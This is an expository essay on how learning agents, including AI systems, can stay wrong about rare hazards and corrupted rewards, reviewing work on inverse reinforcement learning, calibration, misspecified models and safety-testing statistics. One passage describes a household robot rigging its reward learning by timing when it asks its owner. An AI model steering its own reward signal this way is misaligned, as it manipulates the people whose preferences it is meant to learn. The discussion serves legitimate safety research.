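In Theorem 19, corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report. A broken sensor in the shower fits this description, but a distorted u does not. A u that turns a loss of 1,000 into 100 may do so whether the agent suffers a flood, hears about a neighbour's flood or reads about one in a laboratory. If it does, every state is corrupt for floods, and the agent cannot meet either condition of the theorem.

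A repair bill for 1,000 would bypass u if the agent can read it as a number and compare it with the price of insurance. The agent must also have a reason to trust the bill more than its own reaction to the flood, and Theorem 19 does not provide one.

A biased human judge causes the same difficulty. Suppose five judges each have a 20% chance of misjudging a certain kind of loss. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time. If they all learned from the same faulty textbook and err together, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look certain. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational supervisors and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. They also point out that an agent cannot tell a world with no corruption from one where all its sources are consistently corrupt.

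### Inferring rewards from what people do

An agent might avoid biased ratings by inferring what people want from their behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves how inaccurate several standard models can be before an agent infers the wrong reward, even with unlimited data.

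The simplest model assumes that people always choose the best action. If they deviate from this at all, the inferred reward may recommend the wrong policies. Another model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people make mistakes but choose better actions more often. Even if this model is otherwise wrong, an agent that uses it will identify the best policies as long as people take the best action more often than any other. If the agent also needs to rank all the other policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about how error-prone people are.

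None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose someone declines to spend 15 today to prevent damage of 20 in five years. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the damage counts as only 11.8 today, so declining makes sense. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.99 would conclude that the person values the damage at less than 15.8.

The result on transition probabilities matters more here, because someone with a distorted w acts much like an undistorted person in a world with different odds. Suppose a person values money at face value but uses the 1992 w, and pays 25 for cover against a 1% chance of losing 1,000. An observer who assumes accurate weights will infer that the person finds the loss at least as bad as losing 2,500. If the person instead has w(0.01) = 0 and refuses cover at 5, the same observer will infer that the loss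 is no worse than losing 500. In both cases the observer wrongly attributes the effect of distorted probability weights to how bad the loss is for the person. An agent that copied these inferred values to repair its own u would make its u less accurate.

These proofs require exactly the right policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the error in the inferred reward, using a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It concludes that even very mild misspecification of the behavioural model can lead to very large errors. Learning the behavioural model as well doesn't easily solve the problem. The paper cites an earlier proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an agent cannot recover both the reward and the behavioural model from one set of behaviour by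 looking for the simplest combined explanation.

The agent's own actions can also affect what it learns about reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong et al., 2020) considers agents that act while still learning their reward function. Such an agent may have an incentive to steer its learning towards a reward that is easy to earn. Suppose a household robot can earn 10 if its owner says flood protection is unimportant and 4 if the owner says it matters. Suppose also that owners are more likely to say it is unimportant after a dry summer. The robot then does best by waiting for a dry summer before it asks, although the weather has no effect on what a flood would cost.

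Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent cannot use its actions to shift the conclusion it expects to reach. They call a process uninfluenceable if the agent learns only facts about its environment that its actions do not affect, and they show that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Learning from past repair bills would meet this standard because the agent cannot change them, but learning from an owner's answer would not if the agent could influence that answer by choosing when to ask.

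### Checking probabilities against outcomes

An agent with an intact record can check its flood forecasts by counting floods, without deciding how bad they are. The usual test is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% probability occur about 30% of the time in the long run, and likewise for other probabilities. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), A. P. Dawid notes that experienced weather forecasters do well on this test, but that it is easy to pass without being informative, since someone who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated.

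This weakness is serious for dangerous events. Suppose an agent assigns each of ten hazards a 1% chance per year. Nine of them never happen, and the tenth, flooding, has a true chance of 10%. On average, 1% of the forecast hazards occur each year, so the agent is perfectly calibrated, yet it underestimates flooding by a factor of ten. To detect this error, it would have to check its flood forecasts separately, with much less data.

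A proper scoring rule gives a more complete test. It assigns each forecast a penalty based on what happened, in such a way that forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating their real probability. If no other forecast does equally well, the rule is strictly proper. The best-known example is the quadratic score, where f is the forecast and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

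penalty = (f − outcome)²

When the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest at f = p. For an event with a 30% chance, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected penalty of 0.21, a forecast of 0.5 has 0.25, and a forecast of 0 has 0.30. In the ten-hazard example, the agent's expected total penalty is 0.099 a year, and accurate forecasts would reduce it to 0.090. The score therefore detects an error that the calibration test misses, although the differences are small for rare events.

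A bad scoring rule can create the distortion it is supposed to detect. If the penalty is the distance between the forecast f and the outcome, the expected penalty for the same 30% event is 0.3 + 0.4f, which is lowest at f = 0. An agent trained on that rule would learn to treat every event with a chance below 50% as impossible. *Accuracy and Calibration*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), recommends strictly proper rules because they measure a track record of accuracy without distorting the forecaster's incentives.

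An agent can also use observed frequencies to undo w. It first works out the weight it has been giving to an event, for example from the highest price it would pay to avoid a loss of known size. It then groups past events by weight and counts how often the events in each group occurred. An agent with the 1992 w for losses would arrive at something like this:

| Weight implied by choices | Observed frequency |
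| --- | --- |
| 0.040 | 1% |
| 0.111 | 5% |
| 0.454 | 50% |
| 0.775 | 90% |

The agent can use 0.05 instead the next time its choices imply a weight of 0.111. To work out the weight from a price, it needs an accurate u, or at least a known one. The table also applies only to choices with a single possible loss, because w otherwise acts on running totals of probability.

The method fails for the agents that Lee and colleagues worry about most. If w is flat near zero, so that every event with a chance below 2% gets a weight of 0, an event with that weight could be one that never happens or one that happens in 1% of years. If the group is split evenly between the two, the agent would correct its weight to 0.5% for all of them, which is still too low for the events that do happen. To do better, it has to stop sorting events by how likely they seem and directly count how often each kind of event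 happens.

### Recalibration and its critics

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has argued that rationality requires a correction of this kind. Roush (2009), in *Second Guessing*, gives the example of an eyewitness who is 95% confident that John is the murderer and then learns that confident eyewitnesses are often wrong. Write P(q) for the agent's degree of belief in a claim q, and PR for objective probability. Her rule is

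P( q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y ) = y

If an agent believes q to degree x, and thinks that claims like q are true with probability y when it believes them to that degree, it should change its degree of belief to y. For example, a witness who is 95% confident should drop to 70% if witnesses with that much confidence are right 70% of the time. The rule can also raise confidence if the agent learns that it has been too cautious.

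Roush derives the rule from the Principal Principle, which says that a person's degree of belief in a claim should equal what they take its objective probability to be. *Bayesian Recalibration* (Roush, 2017) extends the rule to agents that are unsure of their own reliability. If the witness thinks 70% and 95% are equally likely to be the right figure, the rule gives the average, 82.5%.

One worry is that the agent will never stop doubting itself. After moving from 95% to 70%, the witness could ask how reliable people are who have made the same adjustment. Roush answers that each further step requires new evidence from a narrower set of past cases, and that this evidence soon runs out. An agent with no record of such cases has no reason to adjust again.

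Dawid's theorem raises a more fundamental objection. It concerns a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, who makes a forecast every day after learning how the previous ones turned out. Dawid proves that such a forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. Each forecast is supposed to take account of everything the forecaster knows, including the track record. A forecaster who says 30% and then, without learning anything new, decides that 20% would be better has given two probabilities for the same event on the same evidence. Dawid concluded that anyone who recalibrates sequential forecasts is "being incoherent".

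Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's temperature, so the actual temperature should be equally likely to fall above or below it. After 100 days, the temperature has been above the median on 80 of them. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more such days is less than one in a billion, but a coherent forecaster must still attribute the result to luck.

Dawid did not think forecasters should do this. He thought the result counted against the theory of coherence, and recommended that people treat their own probabilities as they would a statistical program, using them while they work and changing them when they clearly fail. He hoped, without much confidence, that someone might find a coherent set of probabilities that corrected its own calibration. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no such set exists. Belot (2013) showed in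 *Failure of Calibration is Typical* that, for any forecasting system, the sequences of outcomes on which it is miscalibrated are typical in a topological sense. This does not mean they are probable, but it is in tension with a Bayesian forecaster's certainty of being calibrated.

Roush replies in the *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* that her approach avoids Dawid's conclusion because it treats a judgement about one's track record as a claim about objective probability. An agent can then believe something to degree 0.95 while thinking that its objective probability is 0.7. This violates the Principal Principle but not the laws of probability, so the agent can resolve the mismatch by reasoning. The reply fails if the agent is completely certain of both its own degree of belief and its reliability. Roush thinks rationality does not require such certainty, since what someone believes is an empirical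 matter like any other.

Dawid's theorem is a weaker objection when the agent's only fault is its weighting function w, because the theorem applies to a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, and decision weights are not. Under the 1992 function for losses, an agent that weights each outcome separately gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.040 and the remaining 99% a weight of 0.945, which add up to 0.985 instead of 1. Replacing these weights with observed frequencies makes the agent more coherent. The objection applies in full to an agent whose beliefs are wrong but coherent.

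Roush also reports that Teddy Seidenfeld questioned in 1985 whether recalibration adds anything. Theorems show that, given enough suitable evidence, ordinary Bayesian learning converges on the truth anyway. But those theorems concern what the agent believes, so they don't help an agent that gives a correct belief the wrong weight.

Another objection is that a track record does not show where a particular judgement went wrong. In *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roush describes an example from Sliwa and Horowitz in which Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton has reasoned correctly. Both learn that people in their situation are right 60% of the time. If each adopts 60% confidence in their own conclusion, Ana becomes less confident in her wrong conclusion but still favours it. Roush's rule starts from the agent's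 own reading of the evidence, so it too can lower confidence in a wrong conclusion without reversing it.

In a published comment, the statistician Joseph Kadane also found Dawid's practical advice vague about what finite sequence of events should persuade a forecaster that something is wrong. Dawid's theorem concerns an infinite sequence of forecasts, so no finite run of bad ones strictly contradicts it. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one is coherent and will probably be proved wrong within days, but most errors are less obvious.

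## Theory of when a learner notices that its model is wrong

A forecaster who has a definite alternative in mind can answer Kadane's question about which run of events should count as a warning. Bayes' rule gives the odds of one hypothesis against another after new data:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the data under the first hypothesis ÷ chance of the data under the second)

If the old odds are zero, the new odds are zero too, whatever the data. If they are merely tiny, the agent can recover quite fast. Suppose an agent is nearly certain that a hazard occurs in 0.01% of steps, and gives odds of one in a million to the hypothesis that it occurs in 1%. Each occurrence is 100 times as likely under the higher rate, so it multiplies the odds by 100. Each quiet step is slightly more likely under the lower rate, and multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.9999, or about 0.990. After four occurrences in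 400 steps, the odds are

10⁻⁶ × 100⁴ × (0.99/0.9999)³⁹⁶ ≈ 1.9

The agent now thinks the higher rate is about twice as likely as the lower one. If it had counted only the occurrences, it would have put the odds at 100 to 1 in favor of the higher rate, but the 396 steps without an occurrence cut those odds by a factor of about 51. With three occurrences in 400 steps, the odds would still be about 50 to 1 against the higher rate.

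A true rate of 1% produces an average of four occurrences in 400 steps, so this agent typically changes its belief at about that point. Starting from a prior of one in a trillion would roughly double the wait. A tiny prior therefore delays the correction but doesn't prevent it, as a prior of zero would.

An agent that excludes the 1% rate but allows for the 0.01% rate will attribute every occurrence to bad luck. If an agent instead thinks the hazard is impossible and it occurs, Bayes' rule requires division by zero and gives no answer. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), by the economist Cuimin Ba, describes a remedy that Ortoleva proposed in 2012, in which an agent adopts a different prior once it sees something it had thought sufficiently improbable. The agent must already have that other prior available, because Bayes' rule doesn't supply it.

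### Where beliefs settle when every hypothesis is wrong

A set of hypotheses that leaves out the truth is a misspecified model. An agent with such a model still learns, and the statistician Robert Berk worked out in 1966 where its beliefs end up. They concentrate on the hypothesis closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a hazard with true rate p and hypothetical rate q, this is

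D = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The table applies it to a true rate of 1%. The last column shows what an agent that believed each hypothesis would do about a loss of 1,000 if full cover cost 5.

| Hypothetical rate | Divergence from the truth | Choice at a price of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.036 | Decline |
| 5% | 0.025 | Buy |
| 10% | 0.071 | Buy |

An agent that considers only 0.01% and 5% becomes certain of 5%, but one that considers only 0.01% and 10% becomes certain of 0.01% and declines cover it should buy. The divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts the data, not how harmful its errors are, so the hypothesis that fits better can do more harm.

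If a hypothesis makes the hazard impossible, its divergence is infinite, and a single occurrence of the hazard rules it out. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) assume that the agent always has some hypothesis that allows for every possible event, and show that their equilibrium may not exist otherwise. Ba makes a similar assumption. Much of this theory therefore covers agents that underestimate a hazard but leaves out those that think it impossible, the agents that encounter S-black swans.

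Berk's observer only watches. Esponda and Pouzo added actions that affect the data. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium,

- the agent's strategy is the best one given its belief, and
- its belief rests entirely on the hypotheses closest to the truth, judged on the data that this strategy produces.

They proved that if the agent's behaviour settles down at all, it settles into such an equilibrium.

One example is an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises the student, then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent, and the feedback has no effect. Students who have just done very well usually do less well next time, but the instructor doesn't know about this regression to the mean and attributes every change to the feedback. Dishonest feedback, such as criticism of a good performance, carries a penalty that grows with the distance between the performance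 and the average.

Suppose this cost is twice the distance, in standard deviations. An instructor who starts out honest finds that students do 0.8 standard deviations worse on average after praise and 0.8 better after criticism. Criticism seems to work, so the instructor begins to criticise some good performances too. In equilibrium, the instructor criticises everything up to about 0.88 standard deviations above average, which is 81% of all performances. The instructor now praises only the best performances, which are followed by the largest falls, so praise appears to lower the next performance by 1.43 standard deviations and criticism appears to raise it by 0.33.

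This instructor's error persists because their choices determine which students receive praise. A shortage of exploration can't explain it, because the instructor never stops using both kinds of feedback and has unlimited data on each.

### An overconfident learner

In the instructor's case, learning leads to a bad policy and then stops. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, describe a learner that starts with the best action and moves away from it. The learner is certain of its own ability, a, which it overestimates, and it is trying to learn about some outside factor, φ. In one version, its average output is

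a + φ − L(e − φ)

where e is its action and L is the loss from failing to match the action to φ.

Suppose a manager with ability a is deciding how much freedom, e, to give a team with ability φ. Both abilities are really 0, but the manager is sure that a = 1. L is half the distance between e and φ (Heidhues and colleagues use a smooth curve, but straight lines make the arithmetic easier). The manager starts at e = 0, which is correct, and expects an output of 1. The output is 0, so the manager concludes that the team is worse than expected and gives it less freedom, which lowers output further. If the manager waits for a reliable average before each change, the sequence is as follows.

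| Freedom given to the team | Average output | Team ability the manager infers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| −0.67 | −0.33 | −1.11 |
| −1.11 | −0.56 | −1.41 |
| −2 (the limit) | −1 | −2 |

In the limit, the manager expects output of 1 − 2 = −1 and observes −1, so no surprise prompts a rethink, even though output is lower than at the start. If the manager had been unable to change e, the inferred team ability would have stayed at −0.67. Heidhues and colleagues also prove that the manager's beliefs pass a standard statistical check, which compares the estimated noise in output with its true distribution.

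In this model, higher stakes make the agent's mistake worse instead of leading the agent to correct it. If L is 0.9 times the distance instead of half of it, the manager ends up believing that the team's ability is −10 and loses 9 per period instead of 1.

An underconfident manager, who believes a = −1, does much better. Output is higher than expected, so the manager overrates the team and gives it too much freedom. The resulting losses are evidence against this high opinion, and the manager's belief about the team settles at 0.67, with a loss of 0.33 per period. With e fixed at 0, the belief would have reached 2, but the manager would have lost nothing because 0 is the correct action. Acting on what the manager learns therefore brings the belief closer to the truth but causes the loss.

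The overconfident manager's error also does no harm if output depends only on ability and the outside factor combined. For example, a manager who needs to know only the team's total ability, including the manager's own, will get the total right by underrating everyone else.

All this depends on the manager's certainty about a. But Heidhues and colleagues show that a manager who is initially unsure of a still reaches the same false belief about the team if he or she sees his or her own contribution as larger than it is. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* supports the theory with a laboratory study in which biased people formed increasingly mistaken beliefs when they could experiment.

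### Comparing a model with a rival

Unlike the instructor and the manager, who never consider a different model, Ba's agent compares its model with a rival. It acts on its current model while tracking the Bayes factor, which is the probability of all the data so far under the rival model divided by their probability under the model it started with. The agent switches to the rival when this ratio exceeds a threshold, such as 20, and switches back if the ratio falls below 1/20.

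If the instructor compared the mistaken model with the true one, the instructor would eventually reject it. The mistaken model predicts that, among students who receive the same feedback, those who did better the first time will also do better the second time. They don't, so the evidence for the true model keeps growing until it passes any threshold. The manager can keep a mistaken model even after such a comparison, because in the limit it predicts output exactly as well as the true model does.

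Ba illustrates the difference with an artist whose average revenue is (effort + talent) × demand. Effort can be 0, 1 or 2, which costs 0, 1.5 or 5 respectively. The artist's true talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so the best effort is 1, which gives an average payoff of 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.

An overconfident artist who believes their talent is 2, when it is actually 1, can settle at zero effort. True demand is 2, so revenue is 1 × 2 = 2, which the artist explains as a talent of 2 and a demand of 1. If demand were 1, zero effort would be best. The correct model also predicts a revenue of 2 at zero effort, so the artist has no reason to switch to it. One period at effort 1 would be informative, since the artist would expect 3 and earn 4, but the artist sees no point in trying.

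An underconfident artist who claims a talent of 0 never settles on one level of effort. At effort 1 the revenue is 4, which implies a demand of 4, so the artist should work harder. At effort 2 the revenue is 6, which implies a demand of 3, so the artist should work less. The artist alternates between the two, and no single level of demand fits both. The artist therefore eventually switches to any rival model that includes the truth, however reluctant they are to switch.

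Ba proves that an agent can keep a wrong model whatever rival it considers, including the true model, if two conditions are met. First, the model must lead the agent into a situation like the overconfident artist's, where it perfectly predicts the outcomes of the actions it recommends. Second, the agent's prior within the model must give the beliefs that hold in that situation a probability greater than 1 divided by the switching threshold. With a threshold of 20, that probability must be above 5%.

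The second condition is needed because the agent may abandon the model before it has settled down. Suppose the prior probability is 10%. While the agent keeps to the actions in question, the model's score is at least a tenth of the score of a perfect prediction. To pass a threshold of 20, a rival must therefore score twice as high as a perfect prediction through luck. The chance that this ever happens is at most one half.

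A lower threshold makes the agent more likely to abandon a wrong model, but also more likely to abandon a correct one after an unlucky run. Whether the agent keeps its model also depends on which rivals it considers. If it considers only small changes of a particular kind, such as different straight lines when the truth is a curve, the agent can keep a model that predicts imperfectly. If it considers an unlimited number of rivals, one will fit the noise by chance, and the agent may drop even the true model.

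In an earlier version of the paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), Ba applies the theory to investors. Extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market and so never see evidence that they are wrong, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn the true conditions. The same logic applies to avoidable hazards. An agent that exaggerates the danger keeps away and stays mistaken, much like people who stop sampling an option after a bad result. An agent that underestimates the danger keeps exposing itself to it and can learn, but it does so by suffering losses.

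### Data that an agent has no reason to examine

Ba's agent uses all the data it receives. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) consider a person who examines only the data that are useful under their current model. The person abandons the model only if those data become overwhelmingly more likely under an alternative.

The main example is a cold remedy. Suppose it has no effect, and 80% of people recover quickly with or without it. A patient is certain that only 5% recover quickly without the remedy, but is unsure how well the remedy works. The patient therefore tracks recoveries with the remedy, correctly arrives at 80%, and credits the remedy with an improvement of 75 percentage points. Evidence against the 5% figure is plentiful, and nobody who counted 800 quick recoveries among 1,000 untreated people could go on believing it. But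 the patient thinks the untreated rate is already known, so counting seems pointless.

A patient who was unsure about the untreated rate would have to count, and would discover the mistake. This works even if the patient considers only rates between, say, 2% and 10%, because a count near 80% fits none of them. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call this incidental learning. It requires enough uncertainty to affect a decision, because a patient who would make the same choice at every rate they think possible has no reason to count.

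Large losses from an error do not by themselves lead a learner to discover it. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove in a 2018 draft that every error of the kind they study can persist in some environment, and that the loss there can be arbitrarily large. More feedback can also make an error harder to discover. Suppose a worker takes advice from several colleagues without realising that they all talk to one another. If the worker always finds out whether the advice was good, rating each colleague separately is enough, and the worker never notices how similar their advice is. If the worker often doesn't find out, the only way to rate colleagues is to compare their advice, which reveals the similarity.

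The draft also shows that someone who examines only what their model requires will never notice an event that the model treats as impossible. For an agent who pays full attention, one such event is enough to refute the model. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues concede that their assumption is unrealistic for spectacular events, since anyone would notice a mushroom cloud on the horizon. Their theory is more convincing for patterns that people notice only if they keep count. For example, a house owner could easily fail to notice that the river has nearly overflowed in three of the last ten years, even though they would notice a flood.

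They acknowledge another weakness. If the agent gave the truth any probability above zero, it would notice its error in the long run, because they assume that it examines anything that might prove useful, however unlikely that is. They defend combining this assumption with a probability of zero for the truth as a simplified picture of an agent for whom attention takes a little effort. Such an agent would not bother to check a possibility that it thought extremely remote.

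### Priors that rule out exploration

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues assume that people can see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Without that information, an agent can stay wrong even if it pays full attention and its prior rules nothing out. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, gives some probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this agent can still keep following almost any policy forever.

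They do so by constructing a "dogmatic prior". They start with any policy that a computer could carry out and define a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever deviates, it receives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The prior assigns this world a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and assigns the remaining ε/(1 + ε) to an ordinary mixture of all environments. With ε = 0.1, the weights are about 0.91 and 0.09.

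The agent gives the ordinary mixture a weight of 0.09 and expects a reward from deviating only if that mixture is right. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it expects at most 0.09 from deviating. It will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so, even if another policy would earn 1. More experience doesn't change this, because both parts of the prior predict the same observations while the agent follows the policy, so their weights stay at 0.91 and 0.09.

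Leike and Hutter chose this prior to cause trouble, and nothing suggests that a typical agent would have it. But their example shows that an agent can give the truth a positive probability and still fail to find it. They suggest adding exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one way to do this, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. With a 9% chance of picking the ordinary mixture, the agent would soon deviate, and any reward above 0 would prove that it was not in hell. But if the fear were justified, the agent would lose all future reward by deviating.

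### Allowing for error without finding it

Some recent work studies how an agent should act when it may never find the right model. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) considers a decision maker who regards every available model as a simplification and guards against bad cases that none of the models describes exactly. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025), the agent becomes less cautious when its models explain past observations well, and this can make its behaviour go in cycles. Adjusting caution in this way would not have helped the overconfident manager much, since the manager's model ends up explaining the data very well.

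Infra-Bayesianism is a more radical version of the same idea. It separates uncertainty that an agent can express as probabilities from uncertainty that it can't, and judges each action by the worst case under the second kind. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent on this principle in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

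They tested it on a choice between two options. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, unlike a safe one, the better option also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The reported losses imply that this happens on 1% of tries and that a run lasts 100 steps. The Bayesian agents started with a specific probability of being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign one.

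| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The third agent acted reasonably on its beliefs. Once it knew which option gave more reward, it expected to gain 0.4 per try from choosing it, against an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.1. It would have avoided the option if it had put the chance of a risky world above about 4%. Almost the only evidence that could raise its estimate was the catastrophe.

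The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the catastrophe without learning which world it was in. In safe worlds, its regret of 39.6 equals the reward lost by taking the worse option in 99 of the 100 steps. Like Ba's pessimistic investor, it avoided the option that could have shown it that the world was safe. The test was also easier than the problem that motivates the method, because every agent considered the risky world possible, and the unsuccessful Bayesian agent only gave it too low a probability. An infra-Bayesian agent not built to consider traps would have had no reason to avoid one. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and single-step decisions.

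### Assumptions that decide the outcome

The theorems showing that Bayesian learning reaches the truth assume that the agent gives the true model some probability from the start, that its actions produce data that the true model and its rivals predict differently, and that it examines those data. Whether these assumptions are realistic depends a good deal on the hazard.

A house owner may think that floods come once in 10,000 years when the real rate is once in 100. The owner will see the floods with or without insurance, so even a very small probability that the owner gives to the higher rate will eventually grow. An owner who overestimates the risk and moves away no longer sees whether the old house floods, and may stay mistaken for life unless a former neighbour passes on the news. If one flood would ruin the owner, the theorems are of little help in either case, because they describe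 learning over an unlimited number of steps and the owner may get only one step.

The second assumption always fails for an agent with a distorted u. A larger loss that u has shrunk leaves the same record as a loss that really was small, so the Bayes factor between the two hypotheses stays at exactly 1, however much the agent explores and however low it sets its threshold for switching.

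## Calculations on how rare events limit learning

An agent with accurate perception and the true model among its hypotheses still has to wait for evidence, and the wait for a rare event can be very long. Suppose a hazard has probability p at every step, whatever happened before. The chance of n quiet steps in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the agent has a probability d of seeing the hazard at least once after

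n = log(1 − d) / log(1 − p)

steps. For p = 0.001 and d = 0.95, this is 2,995 steps, or a little over eight years at one step a day.

A single occurrence says little about the rate. The standard error of an observed frequency is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. For the interval to reach no further than half of p, the agent needs

n = (1.96 / 0.5)² × (1 − p)/p ≈ 15,350

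steps, or 42 years at one a day. Those steps contain about 15 occurrences, and it is the occurrences that matter. A hazard that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many steps. To get within a tenth of the true rate, the agent would need about 384 occurrences.

Agents can shorten the wait by pooling their records if the hazard strikes each of them independently. A thousand agents would need about 16 steps each to collect 15,350 in total. But a thousand houses beside the same river tend to flood in the same year, so their combined records contain little more information about the river than one house's record.

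### What a clean record rules out

An agent that has never seen the hazard can still put an upper limit on its rate. If the hazard has probability p at each step, the chance of n steps without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 steps without the hazard, the agent can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.001.

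In the insurance example, where the loss is 1,000 and cover costs 5, going without cover makes sense only if the yearly chance of a loss is below 0.5%. An owner who relies only on a loss-free record would need 598 years without a loss to be 95% confident that the chance is that low. After 100 such years, the 95% upper limit on that chance is still about 3%, and at that rate cover would be worth six times its price.

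The same rule applies to safety tests. A developer who sends a language model 10,000 prompts and gets no harmful reply has ruled out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. At a million similar prompts a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 could still mean 300 harmful replies daily. Someone with independent grounds for expecting a low rate can be confident after fewer prompts, but that confidence rests partly on those grounds.

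### A formula for how often to correct perception

Lee and colleagues used a calculation of this kind to work out how often an agent should correct its perception. According to their Theorem 5, an agent meets an S-black swan with a probability of at least d if it takes t steps, where

t ≥ log(d / a) / log(1 − b) + 1

Here a and b are lower and upper limits on the chance of meeting an S-black swan in one step. If both are 0.001 and d is 0.95, the right-hand side is about −6,850. Any number of steps satisfies this, even one, although the true chance of meeting an S-black swan in one step is 0.001. Whenever d is greater than a, the bound is below 1 and so excludes no number of steps.

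When d is smaller than a, the formula instead overestimates the number of steps needed. For a 0.0005 chance of an encounter, it gives 694 steps, although one step already provides a 0.001 chance.

The error comes from the proof in the appendix. Lee and colleagues calculate the probability that the first encounter happens at exactly step t, p(1 − p)^(t−1), but they need the probability that it happens at or before step t, 1 − (1 − p)^t. They then divide an inequality by a negative logarithm without reversing it, which turns an upper limit on t into a lower one. The correct, standard formula is log(1 − d)/log(1 − p), which gives 2,995 steps in this example.

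The paper also prints identical expressions for a and b. In the slides, Lee and colleagues distinguish them. In the notation used earlier for Theorem 4, they set

a = p_min × (L − B)/2L and b = p_max × (L − B)/2L

With the earlier values (L = 1,000, B = 100, p_min = 0.005 and p_max = 0.01), a is 0.00225 and b is 0.0045. The standard formula then gives between 665 and 1,330 steps for a 95% chance of an encounter. The factor (L − B)/2L is hard to justify in a world with a few distinct events. If the only S-black swan has a 1% chance of occurring at each step, that is also the agent's chance of meeting it, however large the range of possible rewards.

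The corrected formula supports Lee and colleagues' general advice to correct more often when S-black swans are more probable. But the agent cannot use it to set its own schedule. An agent that gives the event no chance would enter p = 0 and get an infinite wait. Even if a flood occurs, the agent may fail to recognise it and record an ordinary year. The formula is more useful to an outsider who knows p and wants to decide how often to inspect the agent.

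The theorem also assumes that the best policy can move from any state to any other in one step. This doesn't guarantee that the policy will encounter an S-black swan, which is a combination of a state and an action. The policy might visit the state often without ever taking the action.

### How little a forecaster loses by ignoring a rare event

An agent that checks its forecasts with a scoring rule gets a very weak signal about rare events. Under the quadratic (Brier) score, the average penalty for a forecast of f is (f − p)² higher than for an accurate forecast, where p is the true probability. The log score, another strictly proper rule, gives a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability the agent assigned to the actual outcome. The table shows the average extra penalty per step when p is 0.001.

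| Forecast | Extra quadratic penalty | Extra log penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0000010 | Infinite |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000010 | 0.0059 |
| 0.0005 | 0.00000025 | 0.00019 |
| 0.002 | 0.0000010 | 0.00031 |

Under the quadratic score, ignoring the event adds the same amount to the expected penalty as doubling its probability. Either mistake adds a hundredth as much as forecasting 11% for an event with a 10% chance. An agent that wants to reduce its total penalty will therefore work on its forecasts of common events first. The accurate forecaster's average lead over someone who always forecasts zero takes about 15,350 steps to reach 1.96 standard errors, which is as long as it takes to estimate the event's rate to within half its value.

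The log score is much more sensitive. When the event occurs, a forecaster who gave it one chance in a million receives a penalty of about 13.8, compared with 6.9 for an accurate forecaster. The accurate forecaster's penalty is roughly 0.001 higher on each step without the event, so it takes about 6,900 such steps to cancel out the difference. A forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty the first time the event occurs, which no later scores can offset.

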